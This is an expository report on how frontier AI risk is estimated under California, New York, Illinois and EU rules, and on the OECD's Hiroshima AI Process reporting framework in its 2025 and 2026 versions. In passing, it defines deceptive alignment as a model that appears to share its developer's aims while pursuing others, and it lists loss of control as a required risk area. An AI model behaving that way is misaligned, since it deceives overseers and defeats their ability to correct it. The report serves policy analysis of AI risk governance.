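# International bodies as custodians of frontier AI risk methods

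## What a shared method for estimating AI risk is, and what its custodian must do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Several recent laws require the developers of these models to assess whether their products could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. To do this, developers must use evidence about a model, mostly test scores, to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk method is the written procedure for making that estimate, and each developer currently writes largely its own. In some other fields where governments depend on estimates from many parties, such as national greenhouse gas emissions or the riskiness of a bank's loans, an international body writes the method, revises it and answers questions about it. Such a body is the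 method's custodian, and frontier AI does not have one.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

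The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework includes how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases each new model.

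New York and Illinois followed this pattern closely. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that align it with California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, so New York could in principle prescribe a method later.

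Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The other two states have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. But the act mainly requires a developer to follow a framework it wrote itself, so an auditor can find full compliance without any external standard for checking the risk estimate.

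The European Union went into more detail. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes as models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The accompanying General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers can show that they comply with the act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories.

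That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps a signatory follows. The signatory identifies the risks its model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might arise. Four subjects are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then gathers background information, tests the model, traces the path from model to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds back or restricts the model, or adds safeguards, and repeats the steps. It sends a report on this process to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market.

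### Where the method is missing

The Code contains little instruction on risk modelling and risk estimation, the two steps that turn evidence into an estimate. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both, but the Code does not specify a calculation. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever providers accept as best at the time. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid ("unlikely" by "high"), or a range of percentages and euros. Developers also define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, rest on the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

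Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found the same gap in several sets of rules. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They write that the AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments 16 developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but "largely leave the methodological details of those assessments undefined". They also write that the Code does not define "state of the art". That is slightly too strong given the glossary, but the practical point stands because they find no consensus among specialists on what the state of the art is. They do not extend the finding to the RAISE Act or SB 315, but it very likely holds for them too, since both laws borrow California's framework duty.

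The legislators had no finished method to copy. Since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. This works when engineers can list the ways a plant might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, and the harm depends as much on attackers and their targets' defences as on the model itself.

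Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. In one, analysts build attack scenarios step by step, start from historical frequencies, and ask experts how much a given test score should raise each estimate. In the other, they draw a network of linked variables, including defences, and compute the probability that a threat crosses a threshold set in advance. When groups model the same scenario with different structures, their outputs are hard to compare. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so outcomes cannot show which approach is better.

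### Four things to compare

Two results are comparable when a difference between them comes from the systems rather than from how they were measured or reported. Developers produce four kinds of result, and a body that makes one kind comparable may not make the others any more comparable.

- Reported practices are a developer's account of what it does, for example whether it brings in outside testers. A common questionnaire puts such accounts side by side. It does not guarantee that "yes" means the same thing in both, since one developer may have bought a week of testing and another six months.
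- Test results are scores on evaluations, the sets of tasks that show what a model can do or how it behaves. They depend heavily on capability elicitation, the adjusting of prompts, tools and settings so that a test brings out what the model can do. Two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores.
- Risk estimates are statements of how likely and how severe a harm is. To reach one, a developer needs a risk model, an explicit account of how a measured property of the system could lead to harm in the world.
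- Decisions against a threshold are what the developer does about the estimate or the score: release, add safeguards, or stop. Two developers with the same estimate may decide differently because each drew its own line.

People often treat test results as risk estimates without noticing. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. In their view, a benchmark is most useful for showing that a capability exists, and is a poor guide to how likely or how damaging its use would be. Participants in the workshop complained that test results are also hard to compare across organisations because there is no standard reporting template.

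### An invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers, A and B, each want to know how many serious attacks to expect in a year once their model is available. They even agree on the formula:

expected serious attacks per year = attempts × chance of success × the factor by which the model raises that chance

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Factor | Expected serious attacks per year |
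|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Developer B | 50 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Developer A defines an attempt narrowly and takes its factor from a study of novices, whose chances of success the model doubles. Developer B defines an attempt more broadly and studies expert users, who gain less because they already know most of what the model could tell them. B's estimate is three times A's, roughly one attack every 20 months compared with one every five years, even though the two systems could be identical.

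The ranking also depends on which quantity the developers report. Without any model, A's inputs give 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 attacks a year and B's give 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Subtracting these baselines from the totals shows that each model adds exactly 0.1 attacks a year. A regulator might set a risk threshold, a level at which the developer must act. A threshold of 0.5 expected attacks a year would require B to act but not A, while a threshold based on whether the model raises an attacker's chance of success by half would require A to act but not B.

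A written method could remove most of these differences. It would specify what counts as an attempt, which users to study, and whether to report the total or only what the model adds. It would probably also show B that a broader count includes clumsier attempts and so needs a lower chance of success.

The formula would still be crude. Jackson and colleagues describe published models of cyber risk in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Most current risk models also assume that their inputs vary independently, which is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be correlated.

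A shared method also does not guarantee accurate estimates. If the true chance of success in the example were 0.05, A and B could agree on every definition and still both give estimates that are five times too low.

### What a custodian does

A custodian writes the method, updates it, settles disputes about its meaning and checks its use. None of this is clerical work.

A custodian can write a shared method without choosing one official risk model, and the workshop participants leaned against choosing one. They expected the field to need several models, because agreement between models with different assumptions gives some grounds for confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. A custodian could then concentrate on shared definitions, reporting templates and reusable parts. Cybersecurity already has some reusable parts in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps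 attackers take. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

The participants did not agree on how often updates should happen, but most thought that new evidence should trigger them, rather than the calendar alone. A much more capable model or a new kind of attack campaign might be such a trigger. To notice that an assumption has failed, somebody must have kept a list of the assumptions and the evidence behind each.

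The custodian must also settle disputes about what the method's terms mean. If B asks whether a phishing email that a filter stopped counts as an "attempt", the custodian has to answer, and A has to get the same answer. The EU has a partial version of this. The European Commission describes a taskforce of the Code's signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works towards coherent application of the text.

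Workshop participants thought that, to keep checks independent, an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Some wanted developers to build the baseline risk models and outsiders to challenge them. Outsiders need access to do this, but the detailed numbers in a risk model might help an attacker. The participants therefore proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the sensitive parts.

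The existing rules allow for an outside method. In California, a developer's framework must describe how the developer incorporates international standards. Samwald and colleagues say that signatories to the Code may be able to rely on such standards where they cover its provisions. They also mention the international network of AI safety institutes as a possible source of information about risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose.

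Three international efforts might become custodians of a shared method. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework, a questionnaire through which organisations publicly report how they apply a voluntary Code of Conduct. The G7 countries drew up that code in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together ten members, most of them represented by national AI safety institutes or similar bodies, to run joint tests and develop guidance. Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a government-backed review of the evidence on general-purpose AI risks.

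There are two rival expectations about what such bodies achieve. One is that common methods make results comparable. Once A and B count the same attempts and study the same users, a regulator in another country can understand both figures and learn something from a difference between them. The other is that consensus weakens methods, because a government that dislikes a demanding method can refuse it, and the agreed text then includes only what the least willing member accepts.

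Workshop participants raised both expectations. They liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which synthesises many independently built models, but thought its consensus procedure had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. Both expectations can be right. A method may produce comparable estimates and still be weak, and members may then treat it as a minimum to exceed at home or as all that anyone can ask of them.

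Five questions help to tell these outcomes apart, for the three AI bodies and for the older cases alike:

1. What does the body make comparable: practices, test results, risk estimates or decisions?
2. Who must agree before the method is final or can change?
3. How fast does the method update?
4. Who checks that people apply it as written?
5. Which developers and which countries does it cover?

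## The OECD reporting framework in its first round, 2025

By late November 2025, 24 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had filed public reports under the OECD's HAIP framework. They all worked from the same 39 questions, but the questions are so open that two honest answers to the same one can have very little in common. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

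### From the Hiroshima summit to the launch

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. That October they issued the process's main text for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It offers voluntary guidance to organisations working on the most advanced systems.

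The Code lists 11 actions. An organisation should identify, evaluate and reduce risks across a system's life, and keep looking for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. It should publish what its systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose its risk management policies. It should invest in security, help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and research safety and societal risks. The remaining actions are to work on problems such as climate change and health, support international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

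Developers who follow the Code have to evaluate risks, but they may use any procedure they like. The Code contains no steps for turning evidence into an estimate of likelihood or severity, and no measurable level of risk at which a developer must stop. The G7 leaders promised to review and update the Code as the technology changed.

At first the G7 had no way of seeing who followed the Code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, its members committed to monitoring voluntary use of the Code and called on the OECD to design a way to do so. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 working group oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, which the OECD tested from July 9 to September 6, 2024. Twenty organisations took part, from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the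 UK and the US. They included developers, research institutions and firms that sell AI compliance and auditing services. The OECD reported the results to the G7 later that September and spent the rest of the year streamlining the text, checking it against other reporting schemes and building an online form.

Companies had a large part in drafting the framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, a few research and testing bodies, and the non-profit SaferAI. Many of the organisations that later answered the questions had therefore helped to shape them. That probably made the form easier to answer, and it gave companies an early chance to object to anything they did not want to disclose.

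The OECD launched the framework on February 7, 2025 and published the first 19 reports in April, according to *Reporting Framework*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In its launch announcement, the OECD promised that companies would, for the first time, provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risk. Critics who find the reports hard to compare are therefore judging the framework by the OECD's own stated aim. All 13 companies that had pledged in advance to file did so, although Amazon missed the first batch.

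### How a filing works

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* groups its 39 questions under seven themes, each linked to one or more of the Code's actions.

| Theme | Questions | One of the questions, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Do independent outside experts help to assess risks, and how? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do tests inform action on the risks found? |
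| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | Does the organisation publish clear reports on capabilities and limits? |
| Governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | When does the organisation update its policies? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Does it label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What does it do to reduce socio-economic or environmental risks? |
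| Human and global interests | 4 | Does it support education in how AI works? |

Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no box. The rest have an open text field with no word limit, and many combine several questions. Question 1e, for example, covers whether the organisation uses risk metrics and with what caveats, who can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards people who do. An organisation can therefore write at length about its reward programme and barely mention the metrics.

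Filing is voluntary, but the OECD requires organisations that file to answer every question, attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. Before publishing each report in full, the OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work. It does not assess the substance. It may ask for supporting material that is not made public, but does not have to.

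Organisations that complete the form appear on an OECD page under the "HAIP Brand". Under the rules, a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the Code. The OECD can remove an organisation that misses its annual renewal, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report. The last ground could matter a good deal because it would hold a company to what it reported. But the Secretariat does not investigate, so someone outside it, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would have to bring the evidence.

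### Who filed

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, examined the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. Organisations from Japan filed nine, those from the United States seven, those from Canada and Germany two each, and those from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. Eighteen of the organisations had 250 or more employees, and three had fewer than ten.

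Several of these organisations have little to do with frontier AI. The list in the appendix by Bogen and colleagues includes telecommunications operators, a consultancy called Data Privacy and AI, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The Code is for developers of the most advanced systems, but for the framework the OECD defined "advanced AI systems" as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which covers almost any AI product.

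The OECD has published two different counts of first-round reports. Its September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covers 20 submissions, according to the abstract. A later OECD web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives 25 and says the same paper analysed them. The paper cannot have covered 25, because only 24 organisations had filed two months after it appeared. The higher number is probably the total for version 1 of the questionnaire. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the policy group CAIDP, counts 25 organisations in May 2026. Infosys, which describes itself as the first Indian participant, is not among the 24, so it may be the 25th.

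Coverage of frontier developers was good among the large American companies and patchy elsewhere. Meta and Mistral AI helped shape the framework but did not file in 2025. xAI did not file either. Bogen and colleagues note that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the framework went on to use it. DeepSeek and Alibaba could not have filed from China, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. The HAIP Friends Group, which supports the process, consists of 57 countries and one region. The same rule excludes organisations based in 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

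### What the reports contain

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed their 20 reports theme by theme. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the OECD's AI site, lists the main results. Organisations combine numerical metrics with expert judgement, and many use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The larger technology firms pay more attention to society-wide risks and use more advanced methods to evaluate them. Watermarks and similar tools were still mostly being piloted.

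This is a useful catalogue of what organisations wrote about themselves. It can establish that a company reports having a threshold, but not whether that threshold has ever delayed a release. The summary describes comparability across the reports as "sometimes limited". Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, says more bluntly that the analysis reveals wide variance, in part because the form has so little structure. Hersey also points to how often organisations named EU legislation as an influence on their governance. EU law may explain the similarities between the reports better than the questionnaire does.

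Bogen and colleagues gathered evidence more widely. They read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had helped to design the framework or who worked for civil society groups and major AI companies. Researchers were the largest group in the survey, which also reached policymakers, public-interest groups, developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Such a sample can reveal problems that participants in the framework would not mention, but it cannot show how common an opinion is. The counts taken from the reports are more reliable.

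Organisations understood the task differently. Their reports run from 9 to 60 pages, and half are 17 pages or shorter. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with documentation of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the rest took a hybrid or other approach. If one company reports testing for misuse before release as a general policy and another reports it for a single model, a reader cannot tell whether the first tested every model or the second tested only that one.

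Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations in their reports but rarely gave metrics such as error rates or benchmark results. Most also failed to distinguish clearly between measures already in place and those they were planning or piloting. The second problem is more damaging because even a simple table of which companies use outside testers needs to exclude those that only intend to.

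Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to the form, in which many questions amount to "does your organisation do X?" On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail on how they obscure personal information in training data.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that foundation model developers, the companies under the closest public scrutiny, may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more. Some wrote long accounts of their governance but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. These accounts relied on documents the companies publish at their own discretion, such as safety frameworks and system cards (the reports that accompany a new model). Other developers gave short, uniform answers that referred readers to links. Smaller organisations with fewer published documents more often answered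 in the report itself.

Page counts only partly support this. Anthropic's report has 10 pages, but Amazon's has 23, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, all above the midpoint for the group. Length is a poor measure of detail, and a link may lead to far more information than a small firm could offer. But companies can edit or delete the linked pages, so a reader a year later may be unable to reconstruct what a company reported.

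Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. Any effect of these ties would presumably have been to soften the criticism of large developers, so they give little reason to doubt this finding.

### One question, three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each filed a report titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. None of the 39 questions asks for a risk threshold, meaning the line a company draws between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The closest is question 1a, which asks how the organisation defines or classifies types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks".

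| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | One sentence that refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub | A description of two classification schemes | A description of a risk taxonomy and a safety framework |
| Levels named | None | "High" and "Critical" capability | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment |
| Stated consequence | None | "High": sufficient safeguards before release. "Critical": sufficient safeguards before further development | A heightened risk of severe harm if the company does not address it |
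| Measurable value for a threshold | None | None | None |

OpenAI's and Google's answers are partly comparable. Both companies tie their most serious precautions to what a model can do, and both name levels at which concern rises. Google has separate levels for deceptive alignment, which roughly means that a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's answer has no category of that name, but it lists risks to human oversight and control.

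The answers do not show whether OpenAI's "High" is a stricter or looser standard than one of Google's levels. If a new model could guide a novice through half the steps of making a dangerous pathogen, a reader could not tell from either answer whether the model would reach a threshold at either company, and would have to consult the companies' own frameworks. Besides its capability levels, OpenAI rates risks by likelihood and impact and sorts them into acceptable, requiring mitigation and unacceptable, using "defined risk thresholds" that it does not state. It also does not explain how the two schemes fit together.

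Google's answer to the next question, 1b, is more informative. It describes what Google calls early warning evaluations, which have an alert threshold meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If models improve faster than expected, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It also tries to give the model additional tools during testing, so that the results reflect the systems people will probably build with it. The threshold provides a safety margin, and the tools are a form of capability elicitation. Both affect what a test score means. OpenAI describes neither practice in its answers on risk identification. It may well do both, but the form did not prompt it to say so.

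A "yes" to the question about outside experts can cover very different arrangements. Google reports that some external groups tested Gemini 1.5 full-time while others gave it one or two days a week. OpenAI reports that more than 100 external red teamers worked on GPT-4o, and it names the American and British AI safety institutes and the testing organisations METR and Apollo among its outside assessors. Anthropic refers readers to its hub. Google gives working time and OpenAI gives headcount, so their figures cannot be compared. All three companies answered "yes" to the only question with a yes-or-no box, which was about incident reports, and those answers can be compared but give almost no information.

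Anthropic's report complies with the rules as they stood, because it answers each question and a working link is enough to pass the Secretariat's check. The company's hub may contain everything a regulator needs, but a regulator who has to leave the common form to find it is comparing three companies' separate publications, which was already possible before the framework existed.

### Why participants object to scores

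Because the 24 reports answer the same questions, readers will be tempted to grade them. Ema and colleagues tested how the companies would react to being graded. In April and May 2025 they interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations: seven Japanese companies, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke as individuals. In June the researchers invited them to a meeting in Tokyo with Japanese officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking.

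The interviews help to explain why the reports differed. Companies had written for different readers: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers, the general public, or their own staff. A report for a customer's engineers needs technical detail that would be out of place in one for students looking for jobs. Interviewees were also unsure whether to cover specific models or company policy, and whether to answer as developers or as users of AI. Words such as "safety" and "quality" meant different things in different reports. Scoring the reports on a single scale would treat all these differences as differences in merit.

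Ema and colleagues also argue from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Companies that expected a score would write their answers to raise it. The OECD summary reports a related worry among participants, that a ranking could penalise honesty. This objection is serious when nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admits a weakness would score below one that leaves it out. In slides for an OECD workshop that June, Ema and colleagues recorded that the companies preferred a framework that stays "voluntary and non-evaluative".

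Companies have an interest in avoiding grades, and the study heard only from organisations that had chosen to file. Bogen and colleagues point out that firms may resist stronger comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices. They add that careful firms gain little reputation from doing better if readers cannot tell good practice from ordinary practice.

The objections are much stronger against a total score than against a few facts that every company reports. Companies could report in the same terms whether outsiders tested a model before release, for how many days and with what access, and nobody would have to rank them. Ema and colleagues accept that somebody should verify what companies disclose, but suggest that audits might work better outside the framework.

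### The case for an open form

The open form let very different organisations take part. According to Ema and colleagues, some interviewees valued the broad definition of advanced AI because it could include small language models, openly released models and AI agents. A rigid form could also produce misleading answers. Business software providers whose customers control the data have little to report about training data, and TELUS Digital, which does not deploy advanced AI systems, marked several sections "not applicable". If the OECD had required the same figures from everyone, many of these organisations would have had to make up answers or not take part.

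Participants also said that preparing a report made their legal, technical and executive teams talk to each other and exposed practices that nobody had written down. In the University of Tokyo's (2026) handbook for organisations that plan to file, the Japanese telecommunications group NTT credits its role in the Hiroshima process with bringing its global initiatives closer together. Companies could also learn from each other's reports. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had read other firms' reports, and Bogen and colleagues see them as a way for companies to compare their internal governance and converge on shared terms.

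The evidence for these benefits comes mainly from participants' own accounts. Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents whether filing had encouraged changes to internal policy, but they do not report how many said yes. It is also unclear how much participation depended on the open form. Thirteen of the 24 organisations had pledged to file before the first round began, and the OECD has no stricter version from the same period to compare it with. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that the openness could put companies off because staff had to spend time deciding what to include, a burden felt most by small firms without policy specialists.

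Wide participation also matters less for frontier risk than for AI governance in general, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A report from a preparatory school does not help a regulator compare those companies' risk estimates. Detailed answers from six developers would be more useful for that than general answers from 60 organisations.

Despite this dispute, the participants in the OECD analysis and Bogen and colleagues both want separate guidance for developers and deployers, and a mix of structured and open questions. Bogen and colleagues also propose a stable core alongside parts that the OECD can update, examples of good answers, a clear distinction between planned and existing measures, and a note of which statements an outsider has audited. Frontier developers could then face more demanding questions while a small consultancy filled in a shorter form.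 These changes would mainly make reported practices easier to compare. The OECD would still need a question about thresholds, and an agreed way of estimating the risk on either side of them, before a regulator could compare the companies' decisions.

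## The revised OECD reporting framework, 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the HAIP framework on May 28, 2026, less than 16 months after the first version. Most questions now combine tick-boxes with a text field, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD also added a question about how organisations set risk thresholds. It still does not ask developers to estimate how likely or severe a harm is.

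### Who asked for the changes

Participants in the first round, as well as Bogen and colleagues, had asked for a mix of structured and open questions, and for separate guidance for developers and deployers. The OECD took up both ideas. In *Inside AI risk management* (2026), an OECD blog post about the new reports, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo explain that the organisation wanted to simplify reporting, bring in more kinds of organisation and cover developments such as AI agents.

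Companies again helped with the drafting. Microsoft has said it took part in an informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Salesforce also contributed. Its chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that regulatory fragmentation and technology are the main obstacles to responsible use of AI, and that companies need a common framework. A company that reports to several governments has a reason to support standard questions, because it can reuse its answers, but it doesn't necessarily have a reason to support demanding ones.

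In March 2026 the OECD announced on its page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* that it was streamlining the form, and invited organisations to join a pilot. Organisations from seven countries took part, including model developers, application developers and deployers, and individual experts also commented. In its launch notice, the OECD (2026) does not give the number of organisations or list the changes it made in response to them, so it is hard to judge how much the pilot influenced the final version. That version came out within three months of the announcement.

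It is also unclear who had to approve the revision. The G7 countries agreed on the first questionnaire at the end of 2024, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that plan to file. The OECD's launch notice and press release mention no similar agreement for version 2.0. G7 governments presumably accepted it, since the OECD launched it alongside a meeting of their digital ministers in Paris. If the OECD can change the questions without a fresh decision by every government, that would help explain the speed of the revision.

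The OECD also used the revision to add items from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which AI companies had made a few months earlier. These include a question on whether organisations publish statistics about how people use their AI and a tick-box on testing models in under-represented languages.

### From essays to tick-boxes

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven themes and cuts the 39 questions to 31, but these have more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so the form is not obviously shorter. It also separates many subjects that the OECD used to combine. For example, the three subjects of the old question 1e now have their own tick-boxes, so an organisation can no longer hide a missing answer about risk metrics behind a long answer about rewards.

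The old question 1a, on how an organisation classifies risks, changed more than most.

| | Version 1, question 1a | Version 2.0, questions 1 and 1A |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | The same, plus how it defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless it reduces them |
| Form of the answer | One open text field | Five tick-boxes, then text |
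| Practices offered | None | An internal risk taxonomy; extra safeguards at dangerous capability thresholds; alignment with outside frameworks; consultation with outsiders; other |
| Organisations without a threshold | No prompt to disclose this | May describe their policies or decision criteria instead |

Microsoft's 2025 report shows why the old answers were hard to tabulate. Its answer to question 1a begins with general remarks about transparency and economic growth, then describes a risk taxonomy and three capabilities that the company tracks: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft requires further review and safeguards before it releases a model rated "high" or "critical" on any of them. The answer then covers restricted and sensitive uses of its products. A researcher who wanted to know whether Microsoft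 had capability thresholds had to look for them among this other material. On the new form, Microsoft would give the same information in two ticks and a text answer under 1A.

Tick-boxes also prompt organisations to mention things they might otherwise leave out. In 2025, Google described its capability elicitation and OpenAI did not. Question 2 now lists 17 practices for finding and evaluating risks, one of which covers elicitation. This gives readers better grounds for asking why a developer left that box empty.

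Some detail may disappear, however. The old form had a question on whether and how an organisation used independent experts. The new one has a box for independent red teaming and a follow-up on whether any national AI safety institute took part, but no field for how long outside testers worked or what access they had. It has no obvious place for details like those in Google's 2025 account of full-time and part-time testers, although a company could still add them under a broader question.

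A checklist also reflects its drafters' view of good practice. Under copyright, the practices that promote "lawful data use" include hiring an intellectual property lawyer, which is a very low bar, and training AI in ways that make a "non-consumptive use" of data. The "non-consumptive use" option resembles a legal argument AI developers make to defend using copyrighted material, so a company can tick the box merely because it believes its own defence.

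Several terms in the OECD's first questionnaire are missing from the second, including "bias", "disinformation" and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The new text refers instead to fairness, "information integrity" and public benefits. The OECD may have wanted simpler language, or it may have avoided words that the US government disliked. In July 2025 that government had told its standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the American AI risk framework. But the OECD kept a question about environmental research and did not explain the changes in its launch documents, so the new wording is weak evidence of American pressure.

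### Roles, agents and small firms

Organisations now state at the start whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI, and can choose more than one role. Icons beside each question show which roles it is meant for. The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions for model developers and 22 for deployers, who can skip subjects such as the security of test environments.

Only the question about the sources of training data is meant for model developers alone. The OECD therefore used the roles to shorten the form for deployers, but not to ask more of the companies that build the most capable models. Even the question about thresholds for severe risk goes to every respondent, including firms that only use other companies' models.

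The first questionnaire did not mention AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence, for example by using software tools. Question 14 now covers whether an organisation builds or deploys them and how it controls them. The options include limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of its actions. An organisation can also tick "not currently implemented", which makes it easier to admit a gap. Other questions include boxes for risks from interactions between agents, emergency controls that interrupt an agent, and telling users when a system acts on their behalf.

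Small firms get more ready-made answers, more "not applicable" options and a link to an OECD catalogue of tools they can cite. An optional field for staff time and cost could eventually show whether filing takes less time and money, but the OECD has not published figures on this.

### Thresholds, but no estimates

Version 2.0 covers the four kinds of result that a regulator might want to compare very unevenly.

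| Kind of result | What the OECD asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reported practices | Ticks and descriptions in almost every part of the form | In most questions, how thoroughly the organisation applies a practice |
| Test results | Whether the organisation publishes summaries, with links | The scores themselves |
| Risk estimates | Whether it uses internal metrics such as severity scores, and with what caveats | Any estimate of likelihood or severity |
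| Decisions against a threshold | How it defines thresholds, who decides on deployment and on what evidence | A measurable value, or whether a particular model has reached it |

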